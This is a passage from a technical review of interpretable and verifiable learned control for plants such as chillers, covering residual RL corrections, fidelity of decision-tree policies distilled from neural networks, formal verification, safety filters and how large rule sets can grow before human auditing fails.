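The task may not have needed deep RL. Both fixed actions are at the ends of their allowed range, where an engineer would look early. Trying −1, 0 and 1 for each action with all 100 pairs of PI constants would take 900 runs of 200 steps, or 180,000 steps in total, compared with 1.75 million for the 50 TD3 runs. Gu and colleagues did not report such a search. They also reported results for only one target, and the two fixed actions may suit other targets less well, since the formulas that Hein and colleagues evolved changed the shift with the setpoint. Gu and colleagues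 all work for Liveline Technologies, which sells AI for manufacturing, and they ran their tests only in simulation.

### What the operator still cannot see

With a true residual policy, the operator can switch the correction off and keep a controller that engineers already know. This advantage disappears if the base is also a neural network. In *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026), for example, a bounded correction adjusts a learned policy, so engineers can read the limit on the correction but not the policy that remains when it is switched off.

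Even with a classical base, the operator can't say why the correction is 0.8 today when it was −0.3 yesterday in similar weather. Kim and colleagues argue that their correction keeps a clear physical meaning, since it estimates the torque that the observer missed. An engineer therefore knows what the number stands for and can check it against a simulator, but still can't tell why the network produced that value.

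A good classical controller can also hide a bad correction. Suppose a network unnecessarily adds 10 percentage points to a compressor's command. The accumulated-error term in the PID controller gradually falls until it cancels the addition, and the water temperature and compressor power return to normal. The controller has lost part of its range, but the usual displays show nothing wrong. If someone then switches the correction off, the compressor suddenly runs 10 points too low and the water warms until the PID controller readjusts. At the supervisory level, if a correction makes the chilled water one degree colder than necessary, the valves in each room let less of it through, so the rooms stay comfortable and the waste appears only in the electricity bill.

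Kim and colleagues ran into a related problem in training. The better the classical part of the controller cancelled a disturbance, the less the disturbance showed in the arm's movement. A network that learned from that movement therefore could not tell one kind of disturbance from another. An operator who watches only room temperatures has much the same problem.

The remedy is to record the base controller's output and the learned correction separately. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) treats a persistent correction as a sign that the base controller no longer fits the plant. In a chiller, the cause could be a fouled heat exchanger or a sensor that reads two degrees high, either of which a technician can check. But a faulty network can also produce a persistent correction, so the record shows where to investigate without identifying the cause.

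How often the correction reaches its limit is also informative. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Residual DDPG-Augmented Computed Torque Control* (2026), a study of a rehabilitation robot, counts this as a benefit of fixed limits, but warns that they don't ensure the correction stays smaller than the classical command. In earlier work that *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) builds on, a safety filter on a residual policy was active up to about 70 percent of the time for arms with many joints. When a filter intervenes that often, it determines much of the machine's behaviour, so tests of the learned policy reveal little about how the machine will move.

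A limit can contain the consequences of an opaque correction, provided someone has worked out the worst case for the plant when all the corrections reach their limits at once. It is a reasonable safeguard where the plant recovers quickly and the classical controller has range to spare, but a poor one for a plant like the reactor with its valve 96 percent open.

A learned correction is also worthwhile only if it can improve on the existing controller. Schulte and colleagues point out that residual methods assume such improvement is possible, and their screening test can check this before any training. In their simulated reactor, perfect knowledge of the disturbances would have lowered the cost by only 0.3 percent, so a correction would have added an opaque part to the controller for almost no gain.

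## How faithful is a distilled policy to its teacher?

Distillation replaces the neural network with a student policy, unlike a residual policy, which keeps the network running. Engineers then need to know how much of the network's behaviour the student has kept, and the answer depends on what they measure.

### Three measures

Fidelity is the share of decisions on which student and teacher agree. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* calculates it on 20,000 recorded states that the trees had not seen during fitting:

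$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\text{student}(s_i)=\text{teacher}(s_i)\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. Continuous setpoints rarely match exactly, so researchers usually report an average difference instead, such as the 0.78°C in Stieger's office.

To measure the loss of return, an engineer lets the teacher control the plant for whole runs, then the student, and subtracts the student's average return from the teacher's. This is a closed-loop test, because each controller's actions affect its own later inputs. An open-loop test leaves out this feedback, so it can make a student look better than it is. For example, *Extraction of supervisory building control rules from model predictive control of windows* (2012) reports that extracted rules recovered about 90 percent of MPC's energy saving in open-loop tests, while Razzano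 and colleagues give a range of 70 to 90 percent for the same study.

A third measure covers rare states, such as a heat wave or a failed pump. The engineer chooses these states in advance and scores the student on them separately, because they barely affect the average score. Suppose a fault affects one decision in 10,000. A test set of 20,000 states will contain about two such decisions, and a student that gets both wrong can still have a fidelity of 99.99 percent. The test set also has about a one in seven chance of containing none of them.

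Some mistakes reduce return more than others, which is why VIPER weights states, so fidelity and return can rank students differently. Suppose one student matches the teacher in 99 percent of 1,000 decisions, and each of its 10 disagreements reduces return by 20 units, for a total loss of 200. Another student matches the teacher in only 65 percent of the decisions, but each of its 350 disagreements reduces return by 0.1 units. It loses 35 units in total, so it is the better controller.

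### From disagreements to lost return

This example treats each mistake separately, but in a plant one mistake changes the states that follow. The sum still works if each cost includes those later effects. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, relies on an exact version for a teacher $T$ that always takes its most probable action and a student $S$ that also never acts at random:

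$$R_T - R_S = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_T(s)\,A_S\big(s,a_T(s)\big)$$

Here $R_T$ and $R_S$ are the expected returns of the teacher and student, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $d_T(s)$ is the share of time the teacher spends in state $s$, with later steps counting less. $A_S$ is the return gained by taking the teacher's action $a_T(s)$ once and then following the student, instead of following the student throughout. $A_S$ is zero where the teacher and student choose the same action, so only disagreements contribute.

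An engineer who knows only how often the two disagree has to assume the worst about each disagreement. If no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size and the disagreement rate is $\varepsilon$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is $200\,r_{\max}$, the largest possible gap in return between any two controllers, so 99 percent fidelity guarantees nothing about return in this case.

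For a puzzle with a key and a door, Garrido-Merchán used the actual advantages to calculate a limit on the distilled policy's loss. This limit was tighter than the worst-case limit by a median factor of about 13,700. The puzzle has only 16,944 reachable states, so a program can examine every one. For most plants, an engineer would instead have to estimate the loss by running both controllers in a simulator.

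The identity also shows why average return can hide rare failures. It weights each state by the fraction of time the teacher spends there, which may be one millionth for a rare state and is zero for a state the teacher never reaches.

### Low agreement with good control, and the reverse

In *Advanced Control Strategies For The Modulation of Solar Radiation In Buildings*, Piscitelli, Brandi and colleagues (2020) simulated smart glazing in a south-facing London office. They used an ideal MPC controller with perfect forecasts to adjust the glazing and minimise total energy use, then extracted rules from its decisions. Razzano and colleagues, three of whom worked on that study, report that over a simulated year the rules matched MPC's signal only 60 to 65 percent of the time, yet performance differed by about 1 percent.

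A likely reason is that the glass's setting hardly matters at night or under heavy cloud, so many disagreements barely change energy use. Whether 1 percent is a small loss depends on how much energy MPC saved compared with the ordinary threshold rules the study also tested. If MPC used only 2 percent less energy than those rules, a loss of 1 percent would be about half the gain.

The power-grid experiment in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* included a second student, a random forest of 100 trees. The forest matched the network's most probable action in 63 percent of test states, compared with 78 percent for the single tree. Both students completed 59 of 100 episodes, and their average rewards differed by less than 0.1 percent, so the single tree's closer agreement with the network brought no visible benefit. The tree's average reward was 23 percent higher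 than the network's, but its lowest reward in any episode was only 1 percent higher.

A distilled policy can also match its teacher's actions closely and still control poorly. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) describes trees that copied car-driving policies. The largest trees matched more than 99.9 percent of actions on new test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes. Li and colleagues report Pong scores of −7.6 and 21 for trees of equivalent fidelity.

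### Ten networks and their trees

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a preprint under revision, Ringer and Tokic (2026) compared networks with trees of up to 1,024 leaves on ten versions of standard control tasks. Higher scores are better, and the number after ± appears to be the standard deviation across test episodes.

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---:|---:|
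| Acrobot | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| MountainCar | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| Pendulum | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| LunarLander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| LunarLander, continuous | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

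On most of the simpler tasks, the trees nearly matched their teachers. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, they achieved only 56 and 46 percent of their teachers' return. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on the number of leaves is probably the cause.

The spread of scores matters as much as the average. On CartPole, the network balanced the pole for all 500 steps in every episode. The tree averaged 488 steps, about 2 percent fewer. Its mean and spread would fit a controller that lasts all 500 steps in 96 percent of episodes and drops the pole after 200 steps in the other 4 percent. An operator might care more about the occasional failures than about the 2 percent drop in the average.

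### What pruning removes

Ringer and Tokic then tried to shorten the trees. When two neighbouring leaves gave the same action, a program merged them, which changed nothing about the controller's behaviour. To go further, they tried cutting each tree at a fixed depth, and removing splits wherever nearly all the records called for the same action. They also developed a method called DACP, which runs the tree and counts how often each node comes into use. DACP removes a batch of the least-used nodes, runs the tree again, and keeps the change only if the new reward is at least

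$$R_{\min}=\min\big(\max(R_{\text{prev}}-\Delta,\ \Phi),\ R_{\text{base}}-\Delta\big)$$

$R_{\text{prev}}$ is the reward before this cut, $R_{\text{base}}$ is the original tree's reward, $\Delta$ is the largest loss allowed in one cut, and $\Phi$ is a fixed minimum reward. Suppose the original tree's reward was 200, with $\Delta=10$ and $\Phi=160$. If earlier cuts have lowered the reward to 185, it must be at least 175 after the next cut. Small losses can therefore add up, and the reward could fall from 200 to 160 in four cuts. If a batch of nodes fails the test, DACP splits it in half and tries each half separately, so one essential node doesn't prevent all the others from being removed.

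DACP did best on most tasks. On CartPole, it cut one tree from eight leaves to six without losing performance. As trees were cut further, the reward generally declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply, although some cuts to the Acrobot tree raised its reward. The reward changed much less regularly on the continuous version of LunarLander.

| Leaves | Reward | Share of network's reward |
|---:|---:|---:|
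| 1,024 | 237 ± 96 | 90% |
| 713 | 218 ± 120 | 83% |
| 126 | 164 ± 150 | 62% |
| 116 | 138 ± 164 | 52% |
| 32 | 206 ± 91 | 78% |
| 31 | 168 ± 157 | 64% |
| 29 | 185 ± 131 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves scored higher than the one with 126, and removing one more leaf lowered its score by 38 points. Some of this may be chance. With 100 test episodes per tree, a 38-point gap would be about twice its standard error, but with ten episodes it would be smaller than its standard error. The best score in a long series is often partly luck, so a tree chosen from such a curve is worth testing again on new episodes.

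DACP's way of pruning is risky for infrastructure. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely used nodes are crucial, so the program checks the reward after each cut. But the check protects only nodes that matter in the test episodes. If a chiller plant's tree has a rule for extreme heat and the test covers an ordinary summer, the rule will have a visit count of zero. Removing it will not lower the test reward, and the harm will not show until the next heat wave.

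### Where the gap comes from

A student can differ from its teacher because it has too few leaves, but adding leaves can quickly make it unreadable. Garrido-Merchán proves that rules testing one reading at a time can copy a network as closely as desired. Dividing each reading into $B$ levels shrinks the disagreement in proportion to $1/B$. But when the boundary between two actions runs diagonally across $d$ readings, the number of rules grows at least in proportion to $B^{d-1}$. With six readings, halving the disagreement this way could take about 32 times as many rules.

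Adding leaves to a decision tree may not improve control. Bewley cites a tree that copied a network playing a Mario game but earned about 30 percent less reward than the network. Increasing the tree's depth from six to seven doubled its size but did not raise the reward.

Fixed actions in the leaves cause a different problem when the teacher's actions vary smoothly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), a master's seminar project, copied a network that balances a pole on a cart into a tree at most seven levels deep. The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, as the network did. But the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and right, while the network held the pole almost still.

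The task awards one point for every step the pole stays up, so the return shows no loss. On a real valve or compressor, such switching would cause wear. Al-Tamari and Kadour report that the pole swings about 0.5 radians either way, which must be a mistake, because an episode ends at 0.21 radians. An engineer could reduce the switching by putting a short linear formula in each leaf, or by leaving the action unchanged when the error is small.

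The training data can also make the student less faithful. Records of ordinary operation contain few examples of recovery, so the student's errors compound once it leaves familiar states. Al-Tamari and Kadour addressed this by adding random noise to the network's actions while recording, so the data included moments when the pole nearly fell and the network recovered it. The noise produces near-failures in general, whereas DAgger collects the states that the student's own mistakes lead to.

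A tree without memory also cannot reproduce teacher actions that depend on past observations. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) tested distilled trees over 5,000 episodes, and they matched between 83 and 100 percent of the original policies' actions. The researchers deliberately included situations where different behaviours produce the same action now but different actions at the next step, and they attribute part of the mismatch to the trees' lack of memory. In a chiller plant, a network with memory might keep a machine running because it started ten minutes ago. A tree that sees only the current temperatures cannot copy this unless an engineer adds the time since the last start as an input.

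An engineer can usually narrow down why a distilled tree disagrees with its teacher network. If they disagree on the records the tree was trained on, the tree is too small or lacks an input. If the same inputs appear in those records with different actions, a larger tree will not help, because the teacher is acting at random or using memory. If the tree matches the records but makes mistakes in states it reaches when running on its own, it needs better data.

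### Why students sometimes beat their teachers

A student can outperform its teacher just by removing the randomness from the teacher's choices, as may have happened on the power grid. Garrido-Merchán measures this effect by comparing the teacher's return when it samples its actions with its return when it always takes the most probable one. Either version can have the higher return. If a student outperforms the sampling version but not the other, its advantage probably comes from consistency rather than from its rules.

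Garrido-Merchán's method also edits the rules after copying the teacher and keeps only changes that raise the return. With a teacher that had limited training, the edited rules beat the random teacher in all 15 runs, by 0.100 on average. Part of this gain may come from these edits rather than the copying, so it is weak evidence that imitation improves a policy.

Sometimes the teacher is poor. On Acrobot, where a jointed arm must swing its tip up to a target height in as few steps as possible, Li and colleagues' network scored −102, while a tree limited to one node and trained by plain copying scored −84. A network that does worse than so small a tree has probably not learned the task well.

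Ringer and Tokic suggest that their tree beat its teacher network on the first version of LunarLander because the teacher had overfit. A simpler policy might ignore quirks that the teacher had picked up in training. They did not test this, and the teacher may instead have been undertrained, since a different network scored 262 on the continuous version of the task.

### Replacement or explanation?

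Whether a student should match its teacher depends on the student's purpose. Bewley builds on Zhou's 2004 argument about rules extracted from neural networks. Rules that will replace the network should be judged by how well they do the job, while rules that explain a network that stays in control should be judged by their fidelity to it. Bewley sees no sensible compromise between the two criteria, because where the network makes a mistake, the student can either copy it or correct it.

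Outperforming the network is a fault in a student meant to explain it, though an improvement in one meant to replace it. On the simulated power grid, the tree completed 22 more episodes than the network, so in at least 22 episodes the tree kept the grid running and the network did not. A dispatcher who used the tree to predict when the network would fail would be wrong about all of those episodes.

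*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes a similar point, that good control does not show how far a student matches or explains its teacher. In Li and colleagues' Pong results, for example, their tree and VIPER's performed about equally well, but VIPER's tree spent its time in states much less like the teacher's. On a measure where zero means no difference, VIPER's tree scored 0.34 and theirs scored 0.09, so theirs gives a better picture of how the teacher plays.

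Engineers must also choose which states to measure fidelity on. To explain a network, they should normally use the states that the network reaches. Measuring agreement in the states that the student reaches helps to explain why its control differs from the network's, but those states may never occur when the network is running the system. Bewley also allows for measuring fidelity on states of special interest, which for an operator might be those in the hour before a shutdown.

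*Understanding Your Agent* and *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) give an explanation only when the tree's action matches the policy's. This avoids explaining an action the policy did not take, but it can leave up to 17 percent of decisions unexplained, and an operator may most want to understand the unusual ones. Even when the actions match, the tree's explanation may not reflect how the policy chose its action, as Rudin's argument about COMPAS shows.

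### Faults, extreme weather and failed sensors

There is little evidence about rare conditions, because most of these experiments tested students under conditions much like those in training. The Turin trees were never tested on an unfamiliar month, and the factory trees failed in the first year outside their training data. The power-grid researchers write that stronger claims would need more scenarios and adversarial contingencies, meaning failures chosen to be hard for the controller. In one episode they examined closely, the network, both students and a controller that did nothing all failed at around the same time, so copying the network more closely would not have helped.

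Garrido-Merchán gives a clear example of a student failing outside its training conditions, although the task is a puzzle rather than plant control. The player has to find a key and open a door on a square grid. Nine rules about relations between objects, learned on an 8 × 8 grid, scored 0.947 on a 6 × 6 grid and 0.988 on a 16 × 16 one. Decision trees that used exact positions did as well as the rules on the 8 × 8 grid but scored zero on the other two sizes.

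The same idea could apply to a plant. A rule that responds when water is two degrees above the setpoint is likely to keep working if the setpoint changes, whereas a rule that responds at 46°F may not. But a relative rule doesn't protect against false sensor readings.

Suppose a tree's first test is whether the outdoor temperature is above 28°C, and the sensor sticks at 15°C during a heat wave. Every decision then follows the branch for mild weather, whatever the other sensors read. If the tree does not use that sensor, the fault has no direct effect. An engineer can see from the tree which sensors it uses, then freeze each one in a simulator at a low, a normal and a high value. Nine sensors would need 27 tests for each weather pattern.

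The engineer should judge the results by whether the plant stays within its limits. Agreement with the network is a poor standard here, because the network's training may not have included a failed sensor either.

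## What can be proved about a tree or a network?

An engineer can run thousands of simulator tests with frozen sensors, but they can't cover every possible state of a plant because there are infinitely many. Formal verification can prove mathematically that a property holds in every state within a stated range. Decision trees suit this method because each leaf treats a whole range of states the same way.

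### Checking a tree one box at a time

The thresholds on the path to a leaf set upper or lower limits on some of the readings, and the states within those limits form a box. With two readings, the box is a rectangle. Every state in the box gets the same action, so a program can check a property once per leaf.

Suppose a thermostat reads the room and outdoor temperatures and either cools the room or does nothing. The comfort band is 20 to 24°C, and the thermostat must never cool a room that is below the band.

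| Leaf | Outdoor temperature | Room temperature | Action | Can the room be below 20°C? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 30°C | any | cool | yes | fails |
| 2 | 30°C or below | above 23°C | cool | no | passes |
| 3 | 30°C or below | 23°C or below | off | yes | passes |

A leaf fails only if its box includes room temperatures below 20°C and its action is to cool. The first leaf meets both conditions, so on a 32°C day the thermostat would cool a room that is at 18°C. Adding one test to the tree fixes this, so that on hot days the thermostat cools only rooms that are at 20°C or above. An and colleagues checked their building trees in a similar way.

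### Adding the plant

The repaired thermostat never cools a room that is below 20°C, but it can still make a room too cold. Suppose it decides every 15 minutes, and cooling lowers the temperature by up to 0.5°C in that time. If the room is at 20.2°C on a hot day, the thermostat cools it, possibly to 19.7°C.

The property in the table concerns only the policy, so a program can check it without any information about the building. Whether cooling can take the room below 20°C also depends on how the room responds, so that is a property of the closed loop. Using the 0.5°C figure as a model of the room's response, an engineer can raise the new threshold to 20.5°C and prove that cooling never takes the room below 20°C.

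That proof applies to the real room only if the model is accurate. If someone installs a stronger unit that cools the room by 0.8°C per step, the room can fall to 19.7°C even though the proof contains no mathematical error. Smaller modelling choices can also affect the results. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) obtained slightly different results from earlier work on the same problem, partly because the earlier work modelled the physics in steps of a twentieth of a second.

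### Proofs about VIPER's trees

Bastani and colleagues developed VIPER to produce trees that a program could verify, and they tested this on four properties.

| Property | Tree | Time | Model of the plant |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Toy Pong: the paddle never misses | 31 nodes | under 5 s | exact rules of the game |
| Cart-pole: the pole stays up for 10 steps | 3 nodes | 1.5 s | linear approximation |
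| Cart-pole: the system returns to its target | 3 nodes, linear formulas in the leaves | 3.9 s | fifth-degree polynomial |
| Atari Pong: small input changes leave the action unchanged | 769 nodes | under 2.9 s per state | none |

Toy Pong replaces the opponent with a wall. The researchers set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always bounces back up within 40 steps. The same argument would then apply to every later bounce, so the proof would cover games of any length. They wrote the tree and the rules of the game as linear conditions and used the solver Z3 to search for a starting state from which the paddle misses.

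Z3 found a counterexample, although the tree had played perfectly in ordinary tests. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers found a clearly poor action in that region of the tree's behavior and added a test at the top of the tree to override it. Z3 then found no further counterexamples. Lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units also solved the problem. The original network did not fail in this case, so the fault probably came from distillation, but the researchers could not tell whether the network had other faults.

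The cart-pole safety proof is much weaker. It covers only the first 10 steps of a 200-step task, and its linear model is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

For stability, the cart and pole must also settle at their target. Engineers usually prove this with a Lyapunov function $V$, which measures how far the system is from the target and always falls as the system moves. In a system with discrete steps, the conditions are

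$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x_k)>0 \ \text{ and }\ V(x_{k+1})<V(x_k)\ \text{ whenever } x_k\neq 0$$

where $x_k$ is the deviation from the target. For example, if a room's temperature error shrinks by 10 percent per step, the squared error is a Lyapunov function, because it falls by 19 percent per step.

Neither the neural network trained for this test nor the tree copied from it was stable, because the reward only required the pole to stay up. Bastani and colleagues therefore trained another tree to copy a classical controller related to LQR. Their stability proof covers every state in which all four readings are within 0.03 of the target. It applies only inside the leaf that contains the target, so in effect it proves that one linear law is stable.

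The robustness check measures how far the readings can change before the tree chooses a different action. The program finds the nearest box with another action, which requires no model of the game. Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time, checked a separately trained network to a coarser precision. It took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the five states tested and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Tree size also affects how long the check takes. The 7,967-node tree from plain DAgger took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

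### Following the closed loop for longer

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) extended the cart-pole analysis beyond 10 steps. Its program starts with a box containing all permitted starting states. It cuts the box wherever the tree's action changes, uses the physics to calculate where each piece goes, and encloses each result in a new box. It then repeats this for the next step.

The new boxes are slightly too large, so they include a few states that the system can't reach. If every box stays within the limits, the controller is safe. If a box crosses a limit, the danger may be real or may come only from the extra states. The number of boxes can also grow quickly. If every box splits in two at each step, one box becomes about a million after 20 steps. The program limits this growth by discarding boxes that lie inside others.

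The researchers trained 21 new trees with VIPER. They could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and they found failures in 20. Many of these trees were poor controllers, but three had nearly perfect average returns, and two of those three failed in some runs. One failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 random runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of revealing that fault.

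VESPA also uses the states that lead to failure as starting points for more training. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of provably safe steps from 64 to at least 93, but the average return fell from 496 to 423. No run produced a 200-step proof, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. On a version of the mountain car task, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches its goal within 200 steps from every permitted start. Further training without the failure states produced the same proof in 46 runs, so repeated training and checking accounted for much of the improvement.

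Cart-pole has only four readings, and the trees that VESPA retrained were at most seven levels deep. Checking one leaf is easy, but following a tree through hundreds of steps can still exceed a large computer's memory.

### Verifying a network directly

A network doesn't divide its inputs into a short list of boxes, but a program can still calculate limits on its output. Suppose a very small network sets a room's cooling power, in kilowatts, to

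$$c=\max(0,\,T-19)-\max(0,\,T-19.5)$$

and an engineer wants to prove that $c$ never exceeds 0.6 while the room is between 18 and 20°C. Over that range, the first term is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so $c$ is at most 1, which does not settle the question. Splitting the range at 19.5°C does. Below that temperature, the second term is zero and the first is at most 0.5. Above it, both terms are active and $c$ is exactly 0.5.

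Each term here is one unit of the network, which is either on or off. With 300 units there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations, far too many to check one by one. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a leading verifier avoids this. The verifier computes straight-line limits on the output over a whole box of inputs, and splits the box only if they are inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of the smaller boxes at once.

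Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the progress of such tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool settles a case by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Cases settled by the best tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
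| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Predicted operating points for power grids | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 68 of 69 |

Each ACAS Xu case had a time limit of about two minutes. In the original work, checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The best tool also settled all 194 cases in a set that includes networks for choosing video bitrates, the task that Pensieve performs, but only 38 of 60 image-recognition cases. In an earlier test, a leading verifier had taken more than 100 seconds or run out of time on 36 of those 60.

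Most of these properties concern the network alone. In the power-grid cases, the tools checked whether a predicted operating point could break line, voltage or generator limits by more than a set tolerance when demand changed slightly. These checks cover a single moment, but a controller's decisions also affect what happens next. The difference may be serious for ACAS Xu, since *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) cites an analysis titled *Closed-loop ACAS Xu NNCS is unsafe*.

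The control certificates and the quadrotor cases do cover the closed loop, because the network under test includes a model of the plant. For the quadrotor, that model is a small neural network trained to approximate the physics. With a Lyapunov function, the verifier only has to check one step from every state in a region, so it avoids the growing number of boxes that stopped VESPA.

A suitable function is hard to find, so researchers often train one alongside the controller. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) does this and then verifies the result with α,β-CROWN, the tool that Li and colleagues describe. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses another solver to certify a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov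 Functions* (2025) lets $V$ rise temporarily, which makes a certificate easier to find, but reports that the most flexible version is still hard to verify.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without backing it up. The winner made one such error and the fourth-placed tool made 94. An engineer can check a tree's policy with a few lines of code, which leaves less room for such errors.

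Trees therefore keep some advantages over networks, but smaller ones than in 2018. Their policy-only checks are exact and simple, and an engineer can repair one leaf without retraining the rest. The Pong comparison is weak evidence about today's network verifiers, which can handle many small controllers. For closed-loop proofs, trees and networks both need a trustworthy model of the system being controlled. The control examples above have at most six state variables, far fewer than the readings from a chiller plant.

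### Guarding a network with a filter

An engineer can also leave the network unverified and put a safety filter, or shield, between it and the plant. The filter lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. König and colleagues point out that the engineer must then prove the filter safe rather than the network, and must keep the filter in place for as long as the network runs.

Suppose that cooling lowers the temperature of the room in the earlier example by up to 0.5°C per step, and that leaving the unit off on a hot day raises it by up to 0.4°C per step. To keep the room between 20 and 24°C, the filter blocks cooling below 20.5°C and forces it above 23.6°C. Between these thresholds, the filter leaves the network's choice unchanged. The proof depends only on the thresholds and the model of the room, so the owner can retrain the network or replace it with a larger one without repeating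 the proof.

A filter needs at least one safe action in every permitted state. If the room had to stay between 20 and 20.8°C, cooling would be safe only at 20.5°C or above, and leaving the unit off would be safe only at 20.4°C or below. At 20.45°C, neither action would be safe in the worst case, so no filter could guarantee the limits. Real plants have many more states and actions, and *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) automatically builds compact shields for systems that combine continuous physics with switching.

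A filter can enforce a hard limit even if the controller isn't readable. But the filter depends on the same sensors as the controller, so if the thermometer sticks at 22°C, it will allow cooling when the room is at 15°C. It also doesn't check for waste, so a network that cools an empty building all night will pass as long as the temperature stays in range.

### Proof without understanding

A program can check a tree that few people would read in full, such as the Tucson building tree. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) rewrites neural controllers as equivalent trees and studies the effect on verification. Such a tree can help a solver even if a person can't follow it.

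But a program checks only the properties that someone has written down. One cart-pole tree kept the pole up in every test, and the researchers found that it was unstable only because they checked stability separately. Hardly anyone would have thought to write a property forbidding the Turin office's odd rule about cooler forecasts, but an engineer reading the rules could notice it.

A person reading a tree's thresholds is unlikely to find 12 failures in 100 million starting states, because the failures depend on how the tree and the physics interact over many steps. In toy Pong, the researchers needed both the solver and a human reader. The solver found the starting state that led to a miss, and a person then found the bad action in the tree and corrected it.

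## How large can a rule set grow before people cannot audit it?

To find faults that nobody anticipated, a person has to read the rules. The building tree for Tucson has 1,646 leaves. At one minute per leaf, an auditor would need about 27 hours to read it and would probably have forgotten most of the beginning by the end. The Pittsburgh tree, with 599 leaves, would take about 10 hours.

An and colleagues call these trees "fully interpretable" because every test compares a single reading with a threshold. Each test is interpretable, but that is little evidence that anyone can understand 1,646 rules together.

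### Small trees that act together

The three trees that Razzano and colleagues extracted for the Turin office have 7, 6 and 9 leaves, so an auditor who spends a minute on each rule could read all 22 in about 22 minutes. But the controller always applies one rule from each tree at the same time, which allows up to 7 × 6 × 9 = 378 combinations. Reading those at the same pace would take more than six hours.

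The combinations matter because the water temperature, the valve and the outdoor-air damper together determine how much the unit cools. Very cold water may be sensible when the valve is nearly closed but wasteful when it is wide open. An auditor who approves each rule separately has not checked whether the settings make sense together.

Many of the 378 combinations can never occur, because the trees share some sensors. If one rule applies only below 20°C outdoors and another only above 25°C, they cannot apply together. A program can find the possible combinations by checking which boxes overlap. Even so, the number can grow quickly. A chiller plant with 12 setpoints and an eight-leaf tree for each would have 96 rules and about 69 billion combinations. If only one in a million were possible, about 69,000 would remain. A single tree that sets all 12 values in each leaf avoids this problem,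 but it needs a separate leaf for every combination the controller uses.

### Experiments with readers

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) tested how well people could use decision tables, trees and lists of rules to classify a case, check a statement about the model, and decide whether two models were equivalent. The experiment recorded accuracy, time and confidence. Participants did best with tables in which exactly one row applies to each case. They were business students who had never used any of the three formats, so people who work with trees every day might have done better with trees.

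In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) varied the size and shape of the tree. Their trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals, birds and fish. The 69 participants were computing students, researchers and other IT specialists, and 52 of them completed every task. Each task began with instructions and a practice question, which participants had to answer correctly to continue.

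| Task | Correct answers | Average time per question (s) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 |
| Explain what would have to change for the animal to be in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 |
| Find the unusual property of some animals in a class | 72.8% | 25.9 |

In the last task, participants had to find the property that set a minority apart. For example, the tree put most birds in one leaf and a few flightless ones in another. More than a quarter of the answers were wrong, although the largest of these trees had only 11 leaves. Participants were also told that there was something unusual to find, a hint that an auditor looking for a faulty rule does not get.

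Experience helped little with checking a statement but a lot with the harder tasks. People with a doctorate in data mining found the unusual property 89 percent of the time, and students 64 percent. In the explanation task, the figures were 96 and 83 percent. A plant operator may know far more about chillers than either group but be new to decision trees.

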